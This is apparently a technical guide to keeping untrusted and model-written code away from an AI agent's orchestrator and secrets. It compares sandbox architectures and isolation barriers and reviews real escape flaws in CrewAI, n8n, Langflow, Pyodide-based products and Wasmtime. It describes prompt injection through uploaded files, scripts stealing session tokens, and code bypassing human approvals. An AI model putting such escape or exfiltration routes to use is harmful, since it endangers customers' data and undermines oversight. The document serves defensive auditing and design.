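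Extending the list of forbidden modules relied on somebody keeping the list complete. Hardy found the same weakness in protecting Tymshare's billing file by name.

In code, the difference between a silent fallback and failing closed can be very small. This invented example has both:

```python
# Silent fallback
if docker_available():
    run_in_container(script)
else:
    run_locally(script)

# Fail closed
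if not docker_available():
    raise SandboxUnavailable()
run_in_container(script)
```

If Docker stops just after the check in the second version, `run_in_container` produces an error and the script doesn't run. This is safe only if no other part of the program catches the error and retries the script locally, so an auditor should read the error handling around the sandbox as well as the check. On the example platform, failing closed would leave customers without charts during an outage, while running the script locally would produce the charts but make four secrets accessible through their spreadsheets.

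The CrewAI (2026) change log lists a fix for a "code interpreter sandbox escape issue" in a March 15 test release. Two weeks later, CERT/CC reported that there was still no complete patch for all four flaws. SecurityWeek's *CrewAI Vulnerabilities Expose Devices to Hacking* reported the same and repeated the advice to restrict or remove the interpreter.

CrewAI then went further than it had originally planned. In a statement dated May 20, 2026, it said it had removed the interpreter, including the Docker sandbox and the SandboxPython fallback. It told users to choose an external sandbox service such as E2B or Daytona. According to E2B, its tool for CrewAI creates a sandbox for each tool call and closes it afterwards, unless the developer asks for one that lasts. CrewAI also added central checks on file paths and web addresses, which block private networks and cloud metadata services.

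CrewAI says that current releases fix all four flaws. CERT/CC's note includes that statement, but below an older warning about the missing patch, so a hurried reader could miss it. An auditor should check which version the firm has installed, because an old installation keeps the old interpreter. The auditor should also search for `CREWAI_TOOLS_ALLOW_UNSAFE_PATHS=true`, which turns off the new path checks.

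The audit also needs repeating after upgrades. In June 2026, a month after the removal statement, CrewAI (2026) released test versions that allow code blocks and conditional expressions in workflow definitions. A firm that upgraded to remove the interpreter would have to find out where those code blocks run and who can write them.

### The same flaw in two places in n8n

n8n is a workflow automation tool that can connect language models to other services. Its Code node lets users put their own Python into a workflow. In 2026 two disclosures described ways for that Python to escape its restrictions, and in both cases the damage depended on where n8n ran the code.

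*CVE-2026-0863 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes the first flaw. An attacker could use it to take over the whole n8n instance in internal mode, but in external mode could run code only in a separate container beside the main program. According to the entry, this isolation "significantly reduces the vulnerability impact".

Corgea's *n8n has a Python sandbox escape* reproduces the advisory for the second flaw, CVE-2026-25115, which has the same split between modes. The flaw affected installations that had n8n's task runners, Python support and the Code node all switched on. n8n fixed it in version 2.4.8. For anyone who couldn't upgrade immediately, the advisory recommended disabling the Code node or moving to external mode.

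In both cases, the attacker is an authenticated user, and NVD specifies that basic permissions are enough for the first flaw. Neither is a prompt injection attack, and the disclosures don't show how often a model would write the harmful code. They do provide a rare comparison in which the location changes but the flaw and the attacker stay the same. On the example platform, the nearest equivalent is a dishonest customer who asks outright for a harmful script.

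The disclosures' comparison of the two modes rests on judgement, since neither disclosure gives results from attacks on them. External mode also leaves some exposure. If an operator runs the second container in the same Kubernetes pod as n8n, the separation is only partial, as it is for any container that shares the orchestrator's pod.

An auditor can determine the mode from the `N8N_RUNNERS_MODE` setting if someone has set it. The second advisory lists internal as the default, but NVD gives n8n's official Docker image as an example of external mode. Two firms that have never changed the setting could therefore be running different modes, so the auditor has to check each installation.

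### How common these flaws are

No study measures what proportion of agent platforms run untrusted code alongside their secrets. The available counts cover only disclosed vulnerabilities, so they depend on where researchers have looked and what vendors agree to publish.

Shifat and colleagues collected 295 GitHub security advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that mentioned LLM-related terms. Code injection was the most frequent weakness (24 advisories), followed by unsafe loading of saved objects (22) and two categories of command injection (22 and 19). These counts can't be added together because one advisory can have several labels. The researchers found no new kind of coding error specific to LLM systems. This helps auditors because ordinary code-scanning tools already look for the familiar kinds. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers collected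 them.

The researchers judged that 35 of the 295 advisories found by the keyword search concerned packages unrelated to LLMs. The search may also have missed relevant advisories that didn't use the expected words. GitHub's records have no field for whether a model plays any part in an attack, so two of the researchers read a random sample of 100 from the remaining 260 advisories. They assigned 20 to "excessive agency", where a model has too much freedom or permission, and 18 to prompt injection, with ten in both categories.

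Ma and colleagues asked the stricter question of whether an attack needs the model at all. They began with 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a site that pays rewards for flaws in AI software. Five researchers reviewed the records by hand and kept 116. In 75 of these, the flaw was in LLM-related software but the attack didn't depend on a model's behaviour. The other 41 did depend on it, including 20 that involved running code or expressions the model had generated, seven that involved database queries it had written, and seven that involved its choice of tools or arguments.

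Prompt injection appears in 18% of Shifat and colleagues' sample, while model-dependent attacks make up only 1.4% of Ma and colleagues' starting records. Most of the difference probably comes from what they counted. Ma and colleagues started with every recorded flaw in their components, including general machine-learning libraries, and excluded cases with weak evidence for the model's role. Shifat and colleagues sampled only software with some connection to LLMs, and let an advisory have several labels. Both results suggest that an auditor should expect mostly conventional flaws. Among the model-dependent attacks in Ma and colleagues' set, running generated code is the most common mechanism.

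These flaws also tend to be serious. Ma and colleagues report that 51.2% of the 41 were rated critical. Their abstract and main text give different figures for how far this exceeds the share for other vulnerabilities, so that comparison is less reliable than the percentage. The sample is small, and a site that pays for reports may attract reports of more severe flaws.

The same study tested AI repair tools on the 41 flaws, and on average they fixed about a quarter. In one case, LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, ran database commands that the model had written, and an attacker could use one of them to create files. The failed repair made the common mistake of blocking a list of dangerous words, which also rejected harmless queries containing "attach". The developers instead had the database refuse the dangerous operation, however the query was worded. An auditor who finds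 a word filter in front of an interpreter should not accept it as a fix.

The oldest of the three studies is best read as a record of software from 2023 and early 2024. Liu and colleagues found 20 vulnerabilities in their 11 frameworks, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. Developers confirmed 17 of the 20. The researchers then tested 51 applications and attacked 17 successfully, 16 through remote code execution and one through a database query. These results don't show that a third of all such applications were vulnerable, because the researchers had searched for applications that used the vulnerable functions or resembled ones that did.

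They also doubted that sandboxes would suit these frameworks, because conventional ones were too large for lightweight applications and strict limits might break useful features. CrewAI's developers now seem to disagree, since they send users to external sandboxes. Such flaws persist. The five coding agents that Lv and colleagues tested in 2026 had 44 confirmed vulnerabilities in total, of several kinds including code injection, and 12 of them have received CVE numbers so far.

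### Attacks outside the laboratory

Almost all of this evidence comes from researchers who were looking for flaws, but attackers are known to have exploited one in Langflow. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added that flaw, CVE-2025-3248, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025. Langflow lets users write components in Python, and its server checked this code for errors. The check could run parts of the code and didn't require a login, so anyone who could contact the server could run code on it.

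The Langflow attackers did not need prompt injection because they could send their code directly to the server. The case confirms that attackers look for user-defined components in agent software, but it provides little evidence of how often they hide instructions in spreadsheets. CERT/CC and SecurityWeek report no attacks on CrewAI users.

The lack of reports is only weakly reassuring, because an attack through a code interpreter would look much like normal use. The example firm could detect the supplier's theft only if it kept every script and a record of the addresses each script contacted.

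## Deciding where the orchestrator and the code should run

The audit of the example platform found four features that can or might run an outsider's code in the orchestrator's container: the code interpreter, the custom-column formulas, the customers' email templates and the PDF converter. The firm has to decide where that code should run instead, and whether the orchestrator should move too.

*The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) describes the two most common arrangements: the orchestrator stays outside the sandbox and calls it as a tool, or the whole agent runs inside the sandbox. Two newer arrangements keep the code closer to the orchestrator. Google Cloud Run can start a sandbox inside the orchestrator's instance, and LangChain, Chase's company, has built a restricted interpreter that runs inside the orchestrator's process.

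### The orchestrator stays outside and calls the sandbox

In this arrangement, the orchestrator keeps its secrets on the firm's servers and sends each script to a sandbox elsewhere. Code in the sandbox never calls the model, so the sandbox needs no model API key. Anthropic's agent service, Claude Managed Agents, works this way, but its engineers first ran everything in one container.

Security was only one of Anthropic's reasons to stop running the orchestrator in the same container as the code. If the container failed, the session was lost, so engineers had to repair failing containers instead of replacing them. They also struggled to diagnose failures, because a bug in the orchestrator, a lost network packet and a failed container all looked the same from outside. They could have learned more by opening a shell in the container, but it often held customers' data. The orchestrator was also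 designed as if everything it worked on would be in its container, so customers who wanted Claude to work on systems in their own private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the orchestrator themselves.

Anthropic split the agent into an orchestrator, a sandbox and a session log, which is a record of every event that programs can add to but not rewrite. A few functions connect them:

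| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| `execute(name, input)` | Sends an input to a named sandbox or tool and returns text |
| `provision({resources})` | Builds a new sandbox from a standard recipe |
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session log |
| `getEvents()` | Reads selected parts of the log |
| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new orchestrator for an existing session |
| `getSession(id)` | Gives that orchestrator the session's log |

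Because `execute` takes text and returns text, the orchestrator doesn't depend on what kind of machine runs the code or who owns it. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes an option that lets customers host the sandboxes themselves. The code, its files and its network traffic stay in the customer's own environment, while Anthropic runs the orchestrator. If one of the example firm's customers is a bank, it might well ask for the same arrangement.

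The split also makes it possible to replace either part after a crash. If a sandbox crashes, the orchestrator passes the failure to the model as an ordinary tool error. If the model then retries, `provision` supplies a new sandbox. If the orchestrator crashes, `wake` starts another one, which reads the log and continues from the last event, so nothing in the old orchestrator's memory has to survive.

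A builder who copies this design still has to handle lost files and interrupted scripts. The recipe doesn't recreate files that earlier scripts made, so the platform has to save them or run those scripts again. If the orchestrator crashes after sending a script but before recording the output, the log can't show whether the script finished. Running it again is harmless if it only draws a chart, but a script that sends invoices could send them twice.

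The log would also give the example firm the record of scripts it needs to detect a theft, and a hostile script can't edit that record because it is stored outside the script's sandbox.

Anthropic's users mainly noticed that responses started sooner. Anthropic reports that the median time to first token (the wait for the first piece of a response) fell by roughly 60%, and that the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%. In the old design, even a session that never ran any code had to wait while its container started, copied the project's files and fetched pending events. The 95th percentile may have fallen more because the slowest sessions had the longest container set-up, but Anthropic doesn't break the figures down.

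Anthropic gives no times in seconds, and its figures cover only the start of a response. A session that runs code still needs a sandbox, but Anthropic now starts it while the model is already working.

OpenAI divides its agent software in much the same place. The orchestrator runs the agent loop and handles approvals, tracing and recovery. The sandbox side, which OpenAI calls compute, handles files, commands, installed packages and network ports. OpenAI also recommends keeping authentication, billing, audit logs and human review on the orchestrator's side. Several of these aren't secrets, but they need the same protection as secrets, because a script that could approve its own requests could bypass review without stealing a password.

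In OpenAI's software, which is still in beta, the type of sandbox is a setting for each run. A developer can start with a local client and later switch to Docker or a hosted service without changing the agent's definition, but it is easy to forget to switch. The local client, `UnixLocalSandboxClient`, creates a temporary workspace on the developer's own machine, and OpenAI points developers who want container isolation to Docker. If the example firm deployed its prototype without switching, its scripts would again run beside the orchestrator. The code would still refer to a sandbox throughout, so an auditor should search for the local client by name.

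The main drawback is that each execution crosses a network. Chase notes that the delay can add up over many small executions, and that a sandbox that keeps its files and variables between calls reduces the number of trips. The example platform runs two or three scripts per question, so its customers would hardly notice the delay. The firm also has to build or rent a service that creates and removes sandboxes. In return, it can update the orchestrator without rebuilding the sandbox, run several sandboxes in parallel and pay for them only while code is running. People from the sandbox companies E2B and Runloop reviewed Chase's article, so there is some commercial interest behind its list of benefits, but the benefits follow directly from the design.

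Running code outside the orchestrator doesn't isolate customers from each other. LangChain's software gives each conversation its own sandbox by default, but a developer can instead share one sandbox among all conversations with the same assistant, and files then persist from one conversation to the next. The example firm has one assistant for all 200 customers, so if those customers shared a sandbox, one customer's script could read another's spreadsheet even if no secret ever entered the sandbox.

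LangChain also warns that an attacker who controls part of the input can still run any command inside the sandbox and can send data out unless the network rules prevent it. A prompt injection can also still affect the arguments to the orchestrator's other tools. Vercel's *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* recommends giving an agent that works for one customer a tool limited to that customer's data, instead of a general tool that accepts a customer ID. On the example platform, the tool that fetches files from customers' other services should take the customer's identity from the login session and ignore any identity the model supplies.

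This arrangement suits hosted platforms whose orchestrator holds valuable secrets and serves many customers. It works particularly well when running code is an occasional step, as it is for the example firm.

### The whole agent runs inside the sandbox

The orchestrator can also run in the sandbox with the code, while a program outside sends it messages over the network. The agent then works much as it would on a developer's laptop, with direct access to the files it is changing. Chase recommends this arrangement when an agent depends heavily on the state of its environment, such as having particular libraries installed.

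Running the orchestrator in the same sandbox as untrusted code breaks the rule that such code should run outside the orchestrator's environment. As in Red Hat's design for laptops and build systems, this arrangement can still serve the rule's purpose if the sandbox holds no secrets and no other customers' data. A hosted platform needs its secrets, so a trusted control service has to hold them outside the sandbox.

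Browser Use, a company whose agents operate web browsers, has built such a service. Cundric (2026) explains in *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure* that the company's first agents could only browse, and ran on an Amazon service that isolates each run, with no secrets to worry about. The company then let agents write and run Python, and moved them to micro-VMs, small virtual machines that start quickly. According to Unikraft, which supplied the micro-VM software, each agent has only three environment variables: a session token, a session ID and the address of the control service. The control service holds the cloud keys, database credentials and API tokens, and all the agent's outside communication goes through it.

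Browser Use has since changed the underlying infrastructure but kept the design. Cundric describes the aim as agents with "nothing worth stealing" in *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Infrastructure with AWS Bedrock AgentCore*. The company reports running millions of agents this way, which is good evidence that the design is practical at scale. It is weaker evidence that the design is secure, because the accounts come from the company and its supplier rather than from independent tests.

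While the session lasts, a hostile script can read the session token and use it to send the control service any request that the agent could send. The control service therefore has to tie each token to one customer and refuse requests for anything else. If the example firm did this, a script in one customer's session could still waste the firm's money on model calls and read that customer's files, but it couldn't reach the other 199 customers. The rule would then apply to the control service, so the firm would have to keep untrusted code out of it.

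The firm could no longer rely on the orchestrator's records about itself, because a script in the same sandbox may be able to stop the orchestrator, alter its program or change its record of what a user approved. Approvals, billing and audit logs would also have to move to the control service.

Without a control service, an orchestrator running inside the sandbox needs the model API key there to call the model. Chase warns that an attacker could then steal the key through prompt injection or a flaw in the sandbox. LangChain tells developers never to put secrets in a sandbox, even short-lived or narrowly limited credentials, because an attacker can use any credential that the agent can. The agent's code and prompts are also easier to copy when they are in the sandbox, which matters to a firm that regards them as trade secrets.

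Nuno Campos of Witan Labs, whom Chase quotes, points out that this setup also prevents any part of the agent from having more privileges than the shell tool. If the orchestrator has a web search tool, the sandbox needs web access, and every script in it gets the same access. A control service only partly solves this. It can block dangerous requests, but it can't easily distinguish the orchestrator's permitted requests from a script's because both use the same token.

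Running the orchestrator inside the sandbox also has practical drawbacks. Developers have to rebuild the sandbox image whenever they change the agent, and the agent can't respond until the sandbox is running, which causes the delay that Anthropic removed.

NVIDIA nevertheless prefers this arrangement on security grounds. Its OpenShell software creates the boundary first, then starts the agent's main program, plug-ins, MCP servers and tools inside it. A separate controlling program, under its own policy, requests the boundary. NVIDIA objects that an agent can decline to use a sandbox that it calls as a tool. The objection applies to any orchestrator that has several ways to run code, only one of which uses the sandbox. This would be true of the example firm if it moved its code interpreter but forgot the PDF converter. The objection is much weaker if the orchestrator's program sends every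 code-running tool to the sandbox, because the model's output cannot then change where the code runs.

Running the whole agent in a sandbox suits coding and browser agents that work for hours in one environment, provided the firm can build the control service. If it can't, it should keep the orchestrator outside the sandbox.

### A sandbox inside the orchestrator's own instance

Cloud Run is a Google service that runs containers without the customer having to manage servers. Pei and Block (2026) announced in *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes* that a program on Cloud Run can start sandboxes within its own instance by calling a command named `sandbox` as an ordinary subprocess. The first version of the example platform already starts Python as a subprocess, so a developer with a similar platform would change very little.

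By default, a script in one of these sandboxes can't read the orchestrator's environment variables, reach Google's metadata server or send traffic out. Anything it writes goes to a temporary layer in memory, which disappears when the sandbox closes. In Google's demonstration, a service started, used and stopped 1,000 sandboxes with an average latency of 500 milliseconds. Google doesn't charge extra for the sandboxes, because they use processor time and memory the customer has already paid for.

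Files are less protected. Google Cloud's *Code execution in Cloud Run* lists secrets among the things a sandbox can't access, but it also says sandboxed code can read the container's root file system, which lets scripts use the packages installed there. In one of its examples, a developer writes a file to the container's `/tmp` folder and then runs it from inside the sandbox. A script could presumably read other ordinary files too.

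On the example platform, those files might include other customers' spreadsheets in a temporary folder, and the vault token if the orchestrator keeps it in a private file. File permissions may not protect them, because processes can gain administrator privileges inside the sandbox. Blocking outbound traffic doesn't stop a dishonest customer, whose script can print another customer's sales figures in its normal output. The firm would have to keep such files off the container's disk or confirm by testing that scripts can't read them.

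Developers can also weaken the defaults in individual calls to `sandbox`. The `--allow-egress` option opens the network, `--env` copies in a variable, and `--mount` shares a folder, which scripts can change unless the developer marks it read-only. An auditor therefore has to read every call, because these choices don't appear in the setting that turns the feature on.

Google Cloud's *Configure sandboxes for services* tells developers to allow enough processor time and memory for the main program and all active sandboxes, which share them. A script that uses too much of either could slow the orchestrator for everyone. A sandbox escape would be much worse because it could give the attacker access to the instance that holds the firm's secrets.

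The script and the orchestrator still share a machine, so this is co-location and doesn't satisfy the rule. It is far safer than a plain subprocess, and it could suit an internal tool on Cloud Run that has one group of users and few secrets. The feature is still in beta.

A larger platform could set up a second service that only runs scripts, give it no secrets and almost no permissions, and call it from the orchestrator. Pei and Block mention a library called ComputeSDK that can start these sandboxes from outside the Cloud Run service. The sandboxes would still start quickly, and there would be little on that instance for an escaped script to access.

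### A restricted interpreter within the orchestrator

In *Running Untrusted Agent Code Without a Sandbox*, Lovell (2026) makes LangChain's case for running orchestration code in the orchestrator's own process. Orchestration code consists of short programs that a model writes to coordinate its own work. One such program might loop over 300 support tickets, give each to a subagent (a helper agent that handles one part of a task), and then combine the answers.

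Such a loop has advantages over separate tool calls. LangChain says that a model asked to make hundreds of calls tends to cover only a sample of the items. With separate calls, each result also goes back into the prompt, whereas a program can filter the results and return only what the model needs. The program needs variables, loops and conditions, but no shell, files or extra packages.

Lovell argues that a conventional sandbox starts as a whole computer, from which builders must find and remove every dangerous ability, whereas the interpreter starts with only the language, and builders add abilities one at a time. The orchestrator supplies each ability as a function, with limits such as how many subagents may run at once. These functions resemble Hardy's capabilities, which a program can use only if someone has given it access.

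The interpreter is QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine that LangChain compiles to WebAssembly and runs with Wasmtime, an open-source WebAssembly runtime. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can affect the outside world only through functions that its host provides. The orchestrator can save the program's entire memory, wait days for a person's approval, and resume the program where it stopped.

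Language-level sandboxes, which restrict what code can do from within a programming language or its runtime, have a poor record. In *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*, Tokarev and Pearl (2026) of the security company Cyera examined seven products that embed Pyodide, a version of Python for WebAssembly, and try to block dangerous Python features. They found a way to escape the sandbox in all seven. Four of the flaws received CVE numbers, with severity scores between 8.3 and 9.9 out of 10.

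| Product | What happened after the report |
|---|---|
| n8n, workflow automation | n8n moved Python to external runners |
| Grist, a spreadsheet | Grist moved Python to Deno, a JavaScript runtime that requires explicit permissions |
| Terrarium, Cohere's code sandbox | Cohere archived the project without fixing this flaw |
| smolagents, Hugging Face's agent framework | Hugging Face removed the WebAssembly option |
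| langchain-sandbox, an earlier LangChain project | The maintainers archived it |
| stlite and cibuildwheel, tools for packaging Python programs | The projects made no code changes and left isolation to whoever deploys them |

The researchers chose targets that shared a design they already knew how to attack, and did not test every similar project they found, so seven out of seven isn't a failure rate for all such products.

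The results also count less against LangChain's new interpreter than they appear to. WebAssembly's memory barrier held in these cases. The products failed because they embedded a complete Python and blocked some routes to the host by name while leaving others open, much as CrewAI did with its list of forbidden modules. QuickJS without added functions has far fewer routes to block.

LangChain's archived project shows, however, that code can bypass permission checks. Developers could set permissions for the surrounding runtime, including whether code could start other programs, but the researchers' route bypassed the part of the runtime that checked this permission. The new interpreter has a comparable gap. According to LangChain, when interpreter code calls a tool, the call skips the human approval that a normal call would need. An optional feature that gives the code access to files skips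 both approvals and file permissions. If the example firm let this code call a tool that sends email, an injected loop could send a thousand messages before anyone saw the first.

Builders therefore have to choose the added functions carefully. Lovell recommends Meta's "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three properties: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The example platform already has the first two, so by this rule its interpreter should have no tool that sends anything out.

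The WebAssembly barrier has also had flaws. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) announced fixes for 12 flaws in Wasmtime, including two critical ones that could let code escape the sandbox. The maintainers found 11 of the 12 in a three-week search with LLM-based tools. The batch was three times as large as the total for 2025 and doubled the number of critical advisories in the project's history. Neither critical flaw affected Wasmtime's most heavily used configuration, its Cranelift compiler on x86-64 processors, but one affected Cranelift on ARM.

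The maintainers take security seriously and deserve credit for searching for flaws and publishing the results. Still, some of the flaws had been there for a long time, and attackers can use similar tools. Every kind of sandbox has flaws, but code that escapes this one lands directly in the orchestrator's process, where all four secrets are available.

Builders also need to check their version of *quickjs-rs*, the package that contains the interpreter. In version 0.1.2, the JavaScript engine ran directly in the Python process, and the documentation warned that it was "not a host-memory isolation boundary". By the July release of LangChain's *quickjs-rs 0.2.5* (2026), the engine ran in WebAssembly. That version requires a Wasmtime release newer than the April fixes. LangChain also warns against restoring saved programs from an untrusted source, so an attacker who can alter the database of paused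 programs may be able to tamper with those programs.

LangChain's documentation is more cautious than Lovell's title. It describes the interpreter as "not a full production sandbox backend" and recommends separate worker processes or containers for hostile workloads from many customers. The example firm has to assume it has such a workload, since any of its 200 customers might upload a hostile file. The firm could run the interpreter inside a container that holds no secrets, but not in the orchestrator.

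The interpreter also couldn't replace the firm's Python sandbox, because it runs only JavaScript and can't install the libraries that draw the charts. It is a reasonable choice for an internal agent that coordinates a few harmless tools for users who trust each other.

### A decision for the example platform

A firm can use different arrangements for different products. Anthropic has a different containment design for each of its three main agent products because the products serve different audiences. The example firm has one product and one kind of customer, so a single arrangement is enough for now.

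The orchestrator should stay outside the sandboxes, and all four features from the audit should run inside them. The formulas and email templates can use the same kind of sandbox as the Python scripts. The PDF converter needs only the document it is converting, so it can run in a sandbox with no network access and return the finished file.

| Arrangement | Choose it when | Main cost | Decision for the example platform |
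|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator outside, sandbox as a tool | The orchestrator holds valuable secrets or serves many customers | A network trip for each execution, and a service to manage sandboxes | Use it for scripts, formulas, templates and PDF conversion |
| Whole agent inside the sandbox | The agent works continuously in one environment, and a control service can hold the secrets | Building the control service, and moving approvals and logs into it | Reject it for now; reconsider if the firm launches a coding agent |
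| Sandbox inside the orchestrator's instance | One group of users shares a small service with few secrets | An escape reaches the orchestrator, and scripts can read files in its container | Reject it; a separate Cloud Run service without secrets would be acceptable |
| Restricted interpreter in the orchestrator | The code only coordinates a short list of harmless tools for trusted users | No Python libraries, and an escape reaches the orchestrator's memory | Reject it; if the firm later needs orchestration code, run the interpreter in a container without secrets |

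## Choosing the barrier between the sandbox and the host

The example firm still has to choose what separates each sandbox from the host, the machine that runs it. Even if the host holds none of the four secrets, a script that escapes its sandbox could read other customers' spreadsheets, because the host will run sandboxes for several customers at once.

The main choices are operating-system restrictions on a process, an ordinary container, gVisor and a lightweight virtual machine. They differ mostly in which program handles the script's requests to the operating system.

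### What happens when a script opens a file

A system call is a program's request to the kernel. The program puts the call's identifying number and any arguments in the processor's registers, then runs a special instruction that switches the processor to the kernel's code, which has full control of the machine. Linux has hundreds of system calls, and a flaw in the code behind any of them could let a script take over the kernel.

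Suppose a script on the example platform opens a file called `sales.xlsx`.

### Process restrictions: seccomp and Landlock

Seccomp and Landlock are Linux features that let a program limit what it, and any program it starts, can do. The script's call still goes to the host's kernel:

1. The kernel runs the seccomp filter, a short set of rules attached to the process. The filter sees the number of the call and its arguments. It can allow the call, refuse it, or pause it and notify a supervisor program. It can't check the file name, because the argument is only the memory address where the name is stored.
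2. The kernel's ordinary file-opening code looks up `sales.xlsx`.
3. Landlock checks whether the file is in a folder that the process may read.
4. The kernel opens the file and returns control to the script.

An escape requires a flaw in the host kernel's code for a call that the filter allows, or in the supervisor if there is one. A strict filter puts much of the kernel's code out of reach. The survey *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) describes Confine, a tool that analyses a container's software to find which system calls it needs. Confine disabled at least 145 system calls across 150 Docker images, which blocked 51 known kernel flaws. The example firm could not be quite so strict, because it doesn't know what code the model will write and would have to allow every call that Python and the charting libraries might need.

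### An ordinary container

A container runtime, such as runc, sets up the container's namespaces and cgroups and then starts the script. When the script opens `sales.xlsx`, the call goes through a default seccomp filter to the host kernel. The kernel looks for the file in the container's filesystem instead of the host's.

An escape requires a flaw in the host kernel or in the container runtime. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) gives the example of CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in the container runtime runc. The runtime left a reference to a host directory open, and a specially made container could use it to reach the host's files. The developers of runc have fixed the flaw.

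### gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the script and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program called the Sentry, and each sandbox has its own. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) explains how the Sentry works with the Gofer, a separate process that handles files:

1. The script makes its system call. In gVisor's default mode, called Systrap, seccomp intercepts the call and redirects it to the Sentry.
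2. The Sentry handles the call with its own version of Linux's file-opening code. Google wrote most of it in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors.
3. The Sentry sends a request for the file to the Gofer, which opens it on the host.
4. The Sentry returns the result to the script.

To escape, an attacker usually needs one flaw that gives control of the Sentry or the Gofer and another in the part of the host kernel that these programs can still call. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks gVisor's isolation below that of a full virtual machine because gVisor still relies on the host's operating system. It also notes that the Sentry doesn't support every system call, so some programs that work in Docker won't work in gVisor.

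### Firecracker and Kata Containers

Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor, a program that creates a virtual machine and provides its virtual disk and network card. Kata Containers is a container runtime that runs each Kubernetes pod in a virtual machine created by a monitor such as Firecracker. Both normally rely on KVM, a part of the host's Linux kernel that uses the processor's virtualisation features.

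1. The script's call goes to the guest kernel, a Linux kernel that runs inside the virtual machine. The host's kernel doesn't see the call.
2. The guest kernel looks up `sales.xlsx`. If the contents are already in the virtual machine's memory, it returns them.
3. Otherwise, it sends a read request to its virtual disk. The processor switches out of the virtual machine, and the monitor reads the data from the host.
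4. The monitor copies the data into the virtual machine's memory, and the guest kernel passes it to the script.

A flaw in the guest kernel gives an attacker control of only that virtual machine. To get out, the attacker also needs a flaw in the monitor, KVM or the processor. Kata often shares a folder from the host instead of using a virtual disk, so a flaw in its file-sharing service could also let the attacker out.

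| Barrier | What handles the script's system calls | Where an attacker needs a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Seccomp and Landlock | The host kernel | The host kernel's code for allowed calls, or the supervisor |
| Ordinary container | The host kernel | The host kernel or the container runtime |
| gVisor | The Sentry | Usually the Sentry or the Gofer, and then the host kernel |
| Firecracker or Kata | The guest kernel | The monitor, KVM, the processor or, with Kata, the file-sharing service |

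Moore and Zenla (2025) object in *Goldilocks Isolation* that KVM is part of the Linux kernel, so a virtual machine that uses it still depends on the host kernel. Their company sells Edera, a rival product that doesn't use KVM. The objection is correct, but a script in a virtual machine can reach much less of the host kernel than one in a container.

No study has measured how often attackers escape from each of these barriers. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of code execution by agents and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs and permission systems on the same benchmark. The ranking therefore depends mainly on how each barrier works and on past flaws. Moore and Zenla analysed seven container escapes from 2022 to 2024 and concluded that giving each container its own kernel would have stopped all seven. *From Hypervisor to Container* also reports how much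 risky kernel code a container can call, which is a measure of exposure and doesn't count successful attacks. More secure runtimes score 4.2 to 7.5 times better than default ones on this measure.

### Start-up time

Moore and Zenla's comparison is the most useful because they tested four of the options on one machine. They used a physical server with an eight-core Intel Xeon processor and 16 GB of memory, and gave each sandbox four virtual processors and 4 GB of memory. They downloaded the container images before the tests. The figures are averages of five runs.

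| System | Start-up time | Prime-number test (events per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | 572 ms | 368 |
| gVisor | 684 ms | 367 |
| Kata Containers | 1,913 ms | 367 |
| Firecracker | 2,422 ms | 184 |

These results probably make Firecracker look worse than it is. Moore and Zenla ran it through firecracker-containerd, software that starts containers inside Firecracker, and suspect this set-up used the four processors inefficiently. They also timed everything up to the start of the container, while the shorter time Firecracker's developers reported in 2020 covered only the virtual machine's boot.

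Process restrictions are much faster to set up than Docker containers. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports that a trivial command took about 6 ms to start and finish under seccomp and Landlock, including about 5 ms of overhead. Docker took roughly 44 times as long on the same laptop-class computer.

The type of barrier accounts for only part of the startup delay, because a data-analysis sandbox also has to load Python and its libraries, which can take longer than starting the container. *Readie* (2026) reduces this delay with memory snapshots, which are copies of a sandbox's memory saved after loading. The system chooses a small set of snapshots that suits varied requests, and it made initialisation 18 to 22 times as fast for work such as data preparation and machine learning. With the same amount of storage, it was 6.3 times as fast as a single large image containing all the software.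 If the example firm used snapshots, it would have to take them before any customer's data entered the sandbox.

A platform can also start virtual machines before anyone needs them. For the example firm, the 1.3-second difference between Docker and Kata matters only if a customer has to wait for it. The platform could start the sandbox when a customer uploads a spreadsheet and use it for the rest of the session.

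### Memory use

Ordinary containers need little memory beyond what the script uses. The Docker sandboxes in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* took about 50 MB each when idle and 200 MB at their peak. At peak usage, 512 of them would use 100 GB, or 5% of the memory of the researchers' server.

Virtual machines need more resources than containers. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. The platform's machines average about 1.6 TB of memory, and one has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 Firecracker micro-VMs. The researchers call these densities "demonstrated operating points rather than hard limits", and the two kinds of sandbox did different work, so the four-to-one ratio is only a rough guide to how much more a micro-VM needs.

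Micro-VMs waste memory because the host and the guest may each keep a copy of the same file, and because a guest doesn't automatically return memory it has finished using. Agents make this worse because they spend much of their time waiting for the model. In DeepSeek's data, about 90% of sandboxes averaged no more than 5% of the processor time they had requested, while their memory stayed occupied. In a test, DeepSeek cut memory use by 21.2% by finding file data that the guest had stopped using and returning that memory to the host.

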